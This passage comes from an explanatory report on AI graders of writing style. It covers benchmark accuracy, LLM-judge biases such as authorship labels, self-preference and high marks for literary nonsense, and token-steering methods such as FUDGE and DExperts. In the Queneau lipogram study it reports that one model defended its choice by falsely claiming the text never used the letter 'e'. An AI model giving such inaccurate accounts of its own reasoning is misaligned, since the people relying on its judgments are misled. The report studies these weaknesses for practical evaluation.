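Most of the general models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, with averages of 41 percent for GPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek-R1 and 52 for OpenAI's o1. But on Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o picked the published author only 7.5 percent of the time, so it was consistently preferring the machine's version rather than guessing. Five examples in the prompt raised its overall average to 54 percent, and adding more didn't help.

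The trained grader's 74 percent is a clear improvement, but the figure depends on giving all five parts of the benchmark equal weight. Weighting them by their number of judgments lowers it to about 70 percent, and leaving out Synthetic Mirror, where the grader is almost perfect, lowers the equal-weight average to 68 percent. The benchmark is also smaller than it looks, with 3,344 different pairs, because four of the parts include each pair twice, once in each order.

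Pangram's result suggests that part of WQRM's 74 percent comes from recognizing machine prose. The detector wasn't trained to judge quality, but it averages 65 percent because it is nearly perfect when one text is human and the other is machine-written. WQRM does seem to have learned something more. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, it scores 67 percent and the detector scores 47. It also beats the detector by 16 points on LAMP-test, where most comparisons are between two machine-written versions.

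The labels are also open to doubt. For Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, which supply 30 percent of the judgments, the researchers assumed that the published author's version was better, and nobody compared the two texts. The assumption is probably right most of the time, but some students may have written the better paragraph. For LM Arena, members of the public chose between two chatbots' answers, and WQRM did no better than guessing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 study of how people judge human and AI writing, found that lay judges mainly look at flow, organization and clarity. The public may want something different from what LAMP's editors wanted. If so, there is no reason to expect a grader trained on the editors' work to predict the public's choices.

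Experts also disagree with one another, so an unknown share of the remaining 26 percent are pairs that no grader could settle. Chakrabarty and colleagues later had nine professional writers rank drafts that WQRM had scored. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring draft only 55 percent of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 percent of the time when they differed by more than three points. Small score differences therefore barely predict which draft a given reader would prefer.

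The grader also becomes less reliable on kinds of writing it didn't learn from. Shaib and colleagues ran WQRM on the news articles and search answers that their copy-editors had marked. Texts with more marked faults tended to get lower scores, but the correlation was 0.48 for news and only 0.19 for search answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores were even less closely related to the editors' yes-or-no judgments of whether a text was "slop", with correlations of 0.25 for news and 0.15 for search answers.

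LAMP contains no paragraphs that people wrote from scratch, so WQRM had little basis for grading the best human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 by creative-writing students who had published in literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. The retrained grader gave prize-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with medians between 4.8 and 6.6 for models working from short prompts. These results suggest that the grader can tell good human prose from machine prose. However, the five authors came from the same group whose work supplied the test passages, so some of the 8.9 may come from recognizing individual writers. Splitting the training and test data by author would have ruled this out.

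### Newer graders and models

Published results for newer systems cover parts of the benchmark or similar tests, so none directly replaces the 74 percent figure. Li and colleagues tested graders on the LM Arena pairs, the part of the benchmark where WQRM scored lowest. Six openly available graders scored between 53 and 59 percent. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 59.6 percent with no extra training, 61.9 after training on preference labels alone, and 65.2 when training also checked its critiques. The public's choices are therefore partly predictable, and learning from reasons as well as verdicts helped. It also helped Llama in the WQRM study. Adding written explanations to its pairwise training raised its score on the whole benchmark from 57.6 to 70.2 percent, though the much smaller ModernBERT did better without them.

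*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for factual accuracy, grammar and length, so that graders couldn't rely on these easier clues. Four scalar graders averaged 52.7 percent, though the exact average is uncertain because two of them have almost identical English scores, which may be a copying error. One grader that reasons before choosing reached 81.8 percent on the English pairs, but two others of the same type scored 57 and 63 percent, so reasoning alone can't account for the high score.

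General models released since then haven't closed the gap. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on a sample of the same creative pairs. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 52.7 percent of the time, and the best model they tested, Qwen3-32B, did so 63.9 percent of the time.

The preference for machine prose has also persisted. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) removed a section from good academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement. As judges, the same models preferred the machine-written section to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers then tuned grading criteria on expert-written sections, and with these criteria the human versions scored higher on new papers. The criteria may capture what experts do well, or, as with WQRM,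 they may reward signs of human authorship. Comparing two human-written sections of different quality would help to tell which.

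## Can a language model judge style reliably?

An LLM judge needs a prompt but no training, so the newsletter editor can write the prompt in an afternoon and change her standard by rewriting a sentence. General models did poorly on the Writing Quality benchmark, where they had to pick the better-written of two texts. But the editor only needs to know whether a draft follows her house style, which she can describe in the prompt.

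### Writing the judge's prompt

Most judge prompts contain a rubric, a list of criteria that explains what counts as meeting each one. If the editor only asks for a style rating from 1 to 10, the model will apply whatever standard it picked up in training. Her rubric might read:

> Read the notes and the two drafts, A and B. Check each draft against these points.
>
> 1. The first sentence gives the news, with no comment before it.
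> 2. The draft includes every fact in the notes and adds no others.
> 3. The draft makes no claim about what the news means for the town.
> 4. A neighbor could say each sentence aloud without sounding like an advertisement.
>
> For each point, quote the words that decided it. Ignore length. Then answer A, B or tie.

Graded examples show the judge how to apply these points. The first library draft fails the first three points. The revision passes the first and third but fails the second because of its mistake about the roof. The revision is a useful example because the editor's trained grader missed that mistake. A few examples may be enough, since GPT-4o did no better with more than five on the Writing Quality benchmark.

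An LLM judge can score each draft separately or choose the better of two. A stopping rule such as "at least 8 out of 10" requires separate scores, but these can bunch at the top of the scale. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge gave every machine-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and fluency. Such scores can't distinguish between two drafts by the same model. A pairwise comparison can still pick one of them, though the winner may be a bad draft.

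The order of the drafts can also affect the choice. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) cites earlier research that found this bias in LLM judges. A common remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order, and accept a winner only if it wins both times. Suppose a judge picks the better of two similar drafts 80 percent of the time when that draft comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. If the two answers are independent, the better draft wins both times in 40 percent of cases and the worse draft in 10 percent. Half the pairs end in ties, but the judge picks the better draft in 80 percent of the rest, compared with 65 percent when it is asked once with the drafts in random order.

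A prompt can ask the judge to write its reasons before giving a verdict. The generator can use these reasons as a critique, but their effect on accuracy varies. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked judges to predict which of two answers a user would prefer. Written reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 percent when it had information about the user's values, and by less when it had only the user's style preferences. Two of the four judges did not improve, though the study limited how much one of them, Gemini-2.5-Flash, could write.

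### The effect of an authorship label

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. For *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each, they had GPT-4 rewrite the story from a brief instruction naming the style. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which of the two versions fitted the style better.

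In some comparisons, the texts were labeled only A and B. In others, each was labeled with its true author, and in a third group the names were swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared as Queneau's. The table shows how often GPT-4's version was chosen in each group.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

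The texts were the same in every condition, so the labels account for the shift in judgments. The shift was 2.5 times as large for the models as for the people, and each of the 13 models showed a larger shift than the human group.

Queneau's fame might explain part of the effect. To check, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with one text credited to "an award-winning AI" and the other to "a human". The effect was about as large each time. In a second study, 14 models judged stories that all 14 had written. They chose the machine version 39.9 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7 percent when they were swapped.

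One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29 percent of runs when its label was correct and in 64 percent when the label named a human author. People's choices shifted in the opposite direction, from 39 percent to 18 percent, though only about 30 people saw each condition. One model defended its choice by claiming that the text never used the letter. A script would have found all nine uses, so it makes sense to use scripts for any rule they can check.

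In the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version 23 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 90 percent of the time when they were swapped, and their stated reasons changed to match. They treated Wright's heavy phonetic spelling as a sign of commitment to the accent when it carried her label, but as a caricature when it carried GPT-4's. Labels had less influence on the models in an exercise written in a stereotypically feminine voice. They mostly chose Wright's version whatever the label, and people's choices shifted more than theirs did.

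The editor can avoid this bias by calling the drafts A and B and not saying who wrote them. A label such as "written by our editor" on approved paragraphs may have a similar effect, so she should be careful with those too. Haverals and Martin ran their tests between April and June 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

### Biases without a label

Even when a language-model judge isn't told who wrote a text, it may respond to signs of origin in the prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, human readers and an LLM judge evaluated human and machine stories without being told their source. The human readers found the two largely equal in quality, with small advantages for the machine stories in authenticity and elaboration. The LLM judge strongly favored the machine stories, and the paper suggests that it was rewarding language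 patterns like its own.

The Queneau experiment found little of this self-preference. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about half the time, and in the second study they chose the machine version 54.5 percent of the time. The two experiments used different models and texts, but their different questions may also help explain the results. A judge asked how well a passage fits a named style is less able to rely on its general preferences than one asked how creative a story is. If that explanation is right, a specific rubric should reduce self-preference, although neither study tested this.

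A judge's self-preference does less harm when the same model wrote both drafts, because both are likely to share the same habits of machine writing. It matters more when one draft has lost those habits, for instance because an editor rewrote it. A biased judge could then prefer the unedited draft.

Judges also have preferences about length and tone. When Ghate and colleagues gave their six graders no information about the user, most favored longer answers, though Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred concise ones. The group also tended to favor colder and harder-to-read answers. Most of these preferences conflict with the short, plain paragraphs the newsletter's editor wants, and the line "Ignore length" in the rubric may not cancel them. The editor can test this by adding a sentence that says nothing to several approved paragraphs and checking whether the judge prefers the padded versions.

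Wordiness can also make ideas look more original. *AI is Misled by GenAI*, a paper by Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared seven language models with 30 people on a test of finding unusual uses for everyday objects. Automatic scorers rated the models' answers as much more original than the people's. The researchers then made the models' answers less wordy while keeping the ideas, and scored them again.

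The models' median advantage over humans fell from d = 1.46 to d = 0.80, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer went from beating about 93 percent of human answers to about 79 percent. Wording therefore accounted for a large part of the advantage, but more than half remained. The scorers were trained models and tools that measure distance in meaning, so the result doesn't show how much wording would mislead a prompted judge. One way to test such a judge is to reword a draft without changing its ideas and see whether its originality score changes.

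### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, tested how far literary-sounding words alone could raise a judge's score. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes his experiments on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the newest. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made them increasingly far-fetched by adding words from categories such as body parts, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

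The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated them highly and consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

Heilig's research had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and AFP's report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that OpenAI had changed the chatbot to recognize them. If so, a newer model's good result on the published phrases would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

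Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the work, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. He was more worried about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

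*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) offers some support for Shevlin's comparison. It paired ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with GPT-4o stories built on the same premises. Readers who didn't know the stories' origin recognized the machine-written ones as kitschy, even when they liked them better. A single rating out of 10 for "literary quality" combines enjoyment with perceived kitschiness, while a rubric can score them separately. Still, kitsch is very different from gibberish, and settling Shevlin's point would require giving Heilig's sentences to human readers.

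The editor's second rubric point would protect her from the crudest version of this failure, because her notes don't mention an existential void. A judge that rates prose without seeing the notes can't make this check, so a generator optimized against it could drift toward nonsense that sounds impressive.

### Following a stated preference

A judge with the wrong general taste could still be useful if it follows instructions about someone else's. Ghate and colleagues built a benchmark, *EVALUESTEER*, to test this, and ran it on four prompted judges and two reward models, which are graders trained to predict people's preferences. The benchmark contains 288 invented users, each with values drawn from an international survey and preferences on four points of style: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Given a user's profile and two answers to a question,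 the grader had to pick the answer the user would prefer.

The best grader was right just under 75 percent of the time with the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the preferences relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99 percent. That figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly in that setting. The comparison is still informative, because the same pairs became much harder to judge when the relevant preferences were mixed with many irrelevant ones.

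When the graders had to choose between an answer that fitted the user's values and one that fitted the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, they chose the style match more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points.

So the editor should probably keep her rubric short. If her newsletter has a 30-page style guide, the prompt for judging a paragraph about the library shouldn't include the rules for obituaries. The irrelevant material in the benchmark concerned values rather than style, but irrelevant style rules could plausibly distract a judge too.

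### Large differences and small ones

The styles in *EVALUESTEER* are opposites, such as long and short, and telling them apart is easier than comparing two competent drafts of the same paragraph. Moëll's study, which contains some of the best evidence for LLM judges, has the same problem. It used 30 texts in six tiers: literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forum posts. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, had to assign each text to a tier and score it on prose, depth, craft, voice and impact.

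Over five runs, DeepSeek chose the right tier 79.3 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. A second model, Qwen QwQ, was right 65.6 percent of the time, and the two ranked the texts in a similar order. DeepSeek rated the news stories, which had the highest reading level of any tier, well below the literary passages, so it wasn't simply rewarding complicated prose.

However, the tiers also differ in genre, and it is easy to recognize a forum post in which every line starts with ">" or a wire report about interest rates without judging the prose. The model also named the author or work in its reasoning for six of the 30 texts, all from the top two tiers, so reputation may have raised some scores. Moëll collected no human ratings for comparison, so the 79.3 percent measures only agreement with the assigned tiers.

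A second experiment came closer to what a steering loop needs. Moëll damaged five famous passages in controlled ways, for example by changing "124 was spiteful" to "124 was mean" in the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The table shows the average drop in DeepSeek's overall score, on a ten-point scale.

| Change to the passage | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 |
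| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The judge's scores fell clearly when a passage lost its voice or structure. They barely changed when the vocabulary was altered, and the drop of 0.41 is only slightly larger than the typical variation of 0.33 when the judge scored the same text again. Yet its written reasoning often praised good passages for their precise vocabulary. Either the judge's stated reasons don't describe what determines its scores, or it recognized the passages and kept their scores high despite the changes. A critique from a judge like this could lead the generator to revise its word choice without much effect on the score.

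Many of the editor's corrections concern single words. If she changes "vibrant" to "warm", she may care a great deal about a difference that the judge barely detects. Averaging several runs would reduce random variation, but it can't remove a bias that appears in every run.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. Suppose a test contains 80 pairs with an obvious winner and 20 close ones, and a judge gets 95 percent of the first group right and 55 percent of the second. Its overall accuracy is 87 percent, which sounds reliable. But a steering loop soon stops producing obviously bad drafts, and the judge must then compare mostly close pairs, on which it does little better than chance. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped similarly in tests by Jangra and colleagues when a model had written both texts.

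Judges are often checked against average human ratings. For instance, *CLIN* (2026) uses people's ratings of 200 short Persian texts, half by human writers and half by GPT-3.5. The editor needs a check that matches her own use. She could have the generator write two drafts from each of 40 sets of notes and mark the one she prefers before seeing the judge's choice. If the judge agrees with her on 26 of the 40 pairs, its accuracy is 65 percent, but the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so its true accuracy could be barely better than guessing or as high as 80 percent. With 200 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. She should also mark some of the pairs again a month later without seeing her first answers. If she agrees with herself only 80 percent of the time, she can't expect the judge to agree with her much more often than that.

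## How can a grader steer text while it is being written?

Cutting the probability of "vibrant" to a tenth is a simple way to steer the next word, but someone has to choose the word and the size of the cut. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published four methods that use a learned grader to make these adjustments at every step. They tested the methods mainly on topic, sentiment and toxicity, which are easier to label than a writer's style, and mostly on versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Newer systems still use the same ideas. The Antislop sampler (2025), which targets style directly, uses a list of unwanted phrases instead of a learned grader.

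### Shifting the model's activations

A language model stores numbers (activations) for each token it processes, and its predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers a model by changing these activations without changing its weights. The grader in this method, called PPLM, can be a list of words on a topic or a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

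At each step, the grader estimates how likely the text is to have the desired quality. The software then computes a gradient, which shows how to change the stored numbers to raise that estimate fastest, and moves them slightly in that direction. It does this 3 to 10 times. The model then recomputes its next-token probabilities from the altered numbers, and the software draws a token.

Without a limit, this process soon produces unrealistic text that still gets a high score. PPLM therefore adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered probabilities have moved from the original ones. It also blends the steered and original probabilities before drawing each token.

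Steering raised the share of GPT-2 passages that human annotators judged to be on a given topic from 11 to 47 percent, while average fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Sentiment was harder to control. Steering raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19 to 40 percent, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Using the classifier to pick the best of n ordinary passages did about as well, at 42 percent, with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods reached 74 percent.

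### Reweighting the candidate words

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, leave the activations alone and adjust the generator's probabilities. They use Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a word given a style to the probability of the style given the word:

P(next token | text so far, style) ∝ P(style | text so far, next token) × P(next token | text so far)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The generator supplies the last term, and a classifier supplies the one before it. The software multiplies the two terms for each candidate and rescales the results.

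In the newsletter example, the classifier estimates how likely the paragraph is to end up in the editor's approved pile if it continues with each of the three candidates after "offering residents a".

| Next word | Generator's probability | Classifier's score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibrant | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| warm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

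The products sum to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. "Vibrant" drops from the most likely word to a tie for second, but it still appears about a quarter of the time.

Because the classifier scores unfinished text, it has to predict how the finished text will read. A grader trained only on whole paragraphs might give "The library reopens on Monday, eleven" a low score just because it stops mid-sentence. Yang and Klein therefore cut each training text off at every token and give each partial text the label of the complete one. The editor's 40 approved and 40 rejected paragraphs would supply one training example per token.

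The classifier's score for an opening should roughly match the share of paragraphs with that opening that are approved. If half the paragraphs that begin with "The" are approved, that opening should score about 0.5. If only one in ten that begin with "In a move that" is approved, that opening should score about 0.1, and the low score can steer the generator away from it before "underscores the town's commitment" appears.

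A poetry test shows the benefit of looking ahead. In one case, FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would be the tenth syllable. Across 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE met the rules for meter, rhyme and sentence ending 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a version of GPT-2 with extra training for the task and zero for PPLM.

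In a separate test of topic control, a simpler method raised the probability of words on a topic list regardless of what would follow. It often repeated the listed words. People rated the fluency of its text at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

The test closest to style steering involved translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. FUDGE raised the average formality score only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.48, but did not reduce the translations' overlap with human reference versions. When a separate model rewrote the finished translations, formality reached 0.97, but the overlap fell by more than half because the rewriting often lost the original meaning.

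### Using language models as the grader

*GeDi* (2020) gets the style term from a language model that can write either of two classes of text, such as positive and negative, instead of training a classifier on partial texts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can score all the candidates at once.

Suppose the "approved" version of such a model gives "vibrant" a probability of 0.1 and the "rejected" version gives it 0.4. If the text so far favors neither class, Bayes' rule gives "vibrant" a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. "Warm", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, gets 0.6, and "quiet", with 0.2 from both versions, gets 0.5. These scores match the classifier's scores in the FUDGE example.

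Comparing two classes also cancels out much of their shared subject matter. In a model trained on movie reviews, "film" is common in both classes and gets a score near 0.5, so steering toward positive text doesn't turn the output into a movie review. The same would be true of the newsletter's piles if "library" were equally common in both.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM. At those speeds, a 400-token article would take 38 seconds with GeDi and almost 21 minutes with PPLM.

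Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, use two separate models. They train an "expert" on good text and an "anti-expert" on bad text, then add the difference between the two to the generator's logits, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities:

new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the generator, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, while α sets the strength. The formula multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. In the newsletter example, this ratio is 0.25 for "vibrant" (0.1 to 0.4), 1.5 for "warm" and 1 for "quiet". With α set to 2, the new probabilities are about 3 percent for "vibrant", 74 percent for "warm" and 22 percent for "quiet".

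Liu and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 less toxic. Unsteered GPT-2 had a 52 percent chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. GeDi lowered this to 22 percent and DExperts to 13 percent. DExperts still did about as well as GeDi when its expert and anti-expert were each trained on only about 650 comments. This is encouraging for someone with a small reference set, but the comments contained about 41,000 tokens, many times more than 40 short newsletter paragraphs.

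Bad examples, such as an editor's rejected paragraphs, are much less useful for steering without good ones. Steering toward positive sentiment with a model of positive text and a model of negative text made 94 percent of the continuations of neutral openings positive. With only the negative model to steer away from, 61 percent were positive, compared with 50 percent for ordinary GPT-2.

DExperts can also change content along with style. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had it rewrite sentences while keeping as much content as possible. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." The rewrite keeps the sentence's structure but reverses its claim. The expert and anti-expert had learned sentiment from movie reviews, and they guided the rewrite without access to the original sentence.

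### What happens when the guidance is too strong

Each of these methods has a setting for how strongly the grader influences the text. GeDi raises the classifier's score to a power to increase its effect. FUDGE could do the same, but Yang and Klein don't do this because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

A fourth candidate, "Monday", illustrates the danger. The generator gives it a probability of only 0.0001 after "offering residents a" because the phrase would make little sense. But suppose "Monday" appears in many approved paragraphs and hardly any rejected ones, so the classifier scores it at 0.99. The table shows how the probabilities change with increasing weight, which is the power applied to the classifier's score.

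| Weight | vibrant | warm | quiet | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 26% | 47% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 86% | 9% | 4% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 12% | 0.2% | 88% |

At a weight of 10, the generator picks "warm" almost every time, so its writing becomes repetitive. At 20, it usually writes "offering residents a Monday", because the classifier scores "Monday" slightly higher than "warm", and at this weight that small difference outweighs the low probability the generator gives "Monday".

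A common safeguard is to remove unlikely tokens before applying the grader. FUDGE considers only the generator's 200 most likely tokens. DExperts keeps the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities total at least 90 percent. Such cutoffs can also exclude the unexpected word that a distinctive writer would have chosen.

Liu and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, to track how much stronger guidance reduced fluency. For positive sentiment they chose a guidance strength (α) of 3.2, which raised perplexity from 29 to 46 on neutral openings. They stopped there because further increases reduced fluency more for each gain in sentiment.

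Perplexity is a poor measure of style, though, because unusual writing also raises it. In the couplet test, Shakespeare's lines had an average perplexity of 334, compared with 44 for GPT-2's. A sharp rise doesn't necessarily mean the text has become worse, but it is a reason to read it.

*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024) found one such rise when it retested FUDGE on five larger models. On the prompts most likely to produce toxic text, average perplexity rose from 33 to 368, while the toxicity score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. The paper warns that small graders can reduce large models to "puppets". It also promotes a rival method. Because it reports only one setting for FUDGE, the result doesn't show whether a lower weight would have helped.

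*Flow Map Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with a technique that steers a model away from a deliberately weakened copy of itself, using a formula like that of DExperts. Models that work directly with tokens failed at guidance strengths of 10 and above. The paper suggests that strong guidance exaggerates whatever the original model already favored. The tests did not use a style grader, but one that multiplies probabilities could plausibly run into the same problem.

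### Going back to remove a phrase

A generator's worst stylistic faults are often whole phrases whose individual tokens are acceptable. The oldest way to block a phrase is token banning, which sets the probability of its first token close to zero throughout the text. To ban "a testament to", an operator would have to ban the word "a". Banning a single word can also block others. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic", so banning the first piece also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

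The Antislop sampler intervenes only after a complete banned pattern appears. Suppose "a testament to" is on the list and the generator writes "The reopening is a testament to". The sampler returns to the position of "a", lowers that token's probability there, and draws again. The generator might now write "The reopening is on Monday", and it can still use "a" later in the sentence.

The size of the reduction depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

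new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At a strength of 0.2 the sampler divides the probability by 100, and at 1 it divides it by ten billion. Lower strengths let a banned word through when there is no good alternative. Paech and colleagues use the essay on tapestry weaving as an example. The generator has written "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. A separate filter then discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the leading one. "Mural" is only about a twentieth as likely, so the filter removes it and "Tapestry" stays. The sampler then ignores that occurrence to avoid an endless loop.

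At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001 and "Mural" would overtake it, so the right strength depends on how likely the generator is to produce the banned word. In a broader test, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90 percent of banned patterns from ordinary writing but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly required them.

The sampler can also block sentence patterns described by regular expressions. One small model overused the "It's not X, it's Y" construction in its output, and the sampler removed every instance that the expressions could detect.

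### How well the sampler works

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning on 1,000 creative-writing prompts, using Gemma-3-12B and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns drawn from their comparison of the model's output with human writing. The sampler removed every banned pattern and raised the quality score slightly above the ordinary model's 67.8 out of 100. They described token banning's output as unusable with 2,000 patterns, and its quality score fell to 28 with 8,000. The text became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar mistakes.

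GPT-5 gave the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues left testing with human readers to future work. The scoring rubric covered spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition, as well as overall quality. Such a rubric is good at detecting broken text, so the collapse under token banning is convincing. The small improvement with the sampler is weaker evidence that people would prefer the stories it produces, especially since LLM judges' scores don't always match human preferences.

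Like other script graders, a phrase ban can miss the same habit in another form. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which translation models produced slightly different spellings or related forms of the banned words.

The main drawback is slower generation, because the model has to rewrite part of the text each time the sampler goes back. With 1,000 banned patterns, the system produced 69 percent fewer tokens per second. With 8,000, it produced 96 percent fewer, so the same text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few people need such long lists, and think better software could reduce the delay. A list of 50 banned phrases for a newsletter would probably cause much less delay. For uses where speed matters, they also train models to avoid the patterns.

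### What access each method needs

Anyone who runs an open model has its weights and can use any of these methods. Companies that offer closed models keep the weights and may return only the finished text, or the text with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens at each position.

| Method | Grader | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Word list or small classifier | Weights and activations |
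| FUDGE | Classifier trained on partial texts | Next-token probabilities |
| GeDi | Language model that can write in two classes | Next-token probabilities |
| DExperts | One model of good text and one of bad | Next-token logits or probabilities |
| Antislop sampler | List of phrases and patterns | Probabilities of leading tokens, and a way to resume from an earlier point |

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts also need a grader that divides text into the same tokens as the generator, so switching to a generator from another model family may mean training a new grader.

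Steering can work even when the software sees only some of the model's token probabilities. In 2021, OpenAI's service for GPT-3 returned probabilities for only the top 100 tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues still used DExperts to cut one GPT-3 version's chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts from 52 to 11 percent. A shorter list leaves less room for steering, because the software can't promote a token that the service doesn't return.

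Reweighting every token through an outside service is also slow because the software has to choose each token before the service can compute the next. The Antislop sampler reduces this problem by requesting text in chunks and checking each one for banned patterns. Paech and colleagues used chunks of 20 tokens, with the 20 most likely candidates for each position. When the software finds a banned pattern, it can pick a replacement from the stored candidates, but it then has to request the text after that point again. If a service returns no probabilities, none of these methods will work, and the operator has to rely on prompts or on grading complete drafts.

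### Current uses

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of ways to choose a model's next token, treats guidance by a classifier as one of two main kinds of guided generation. It covers PPLM and Reward-Augmented Decoding, which adjusts token probabilities with a reward model. Because this reward model processes text only from left to right, it can reuse its earlier calculations for each new token instead of reprocessing the whole text.

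People who run open models on their own computers also have simpler tools that use no learned grader. DRY and XTC, two samplers from 2024, are meant to reduce repetition. DRY prevents the model from repeating sequences from the current text, but it can't detect a phrase that appears once in every story. XTC removes the most likely tokens when their probabilities exceed a threshold. This may remove a cliché, but it can just as easily remove the plain word an editor wanted. ExLlama, a program for running open models, has a phrase-banning feature similar to the Antislop sampler, but its bans are absolute.

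Recent work applies gradient guidance like PPLM's to diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds. The reward model's gradient helps choose the tokens, but calculating it repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) calculates the guidance once per round and reuses it for several tokens. It still updates the generator's own probabilities after filling each blank, and it postpones any token for which the generator's confidence is low. On three benchmarks it ran up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time, with similar quality. Like PPLM, it needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits open models better than closed services.

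## How can a grader choose among drafts and guide their revision?

When a service returns only finished text, the operator can request several drafts and keep the best one, or request one draft and have the generator revise it.

### Choosing among n drafts

In best-of-n, the generator writes n drafts from the same notes, the grader scores each one, and the software keeps the highest-scoring draft. Suppose one in 20 drafts is good enough for the newsletter. A batch of 16 will then include at least one good draft 56 percent of the time, but the software will keep a good draft only if the grader gives it the highest score.

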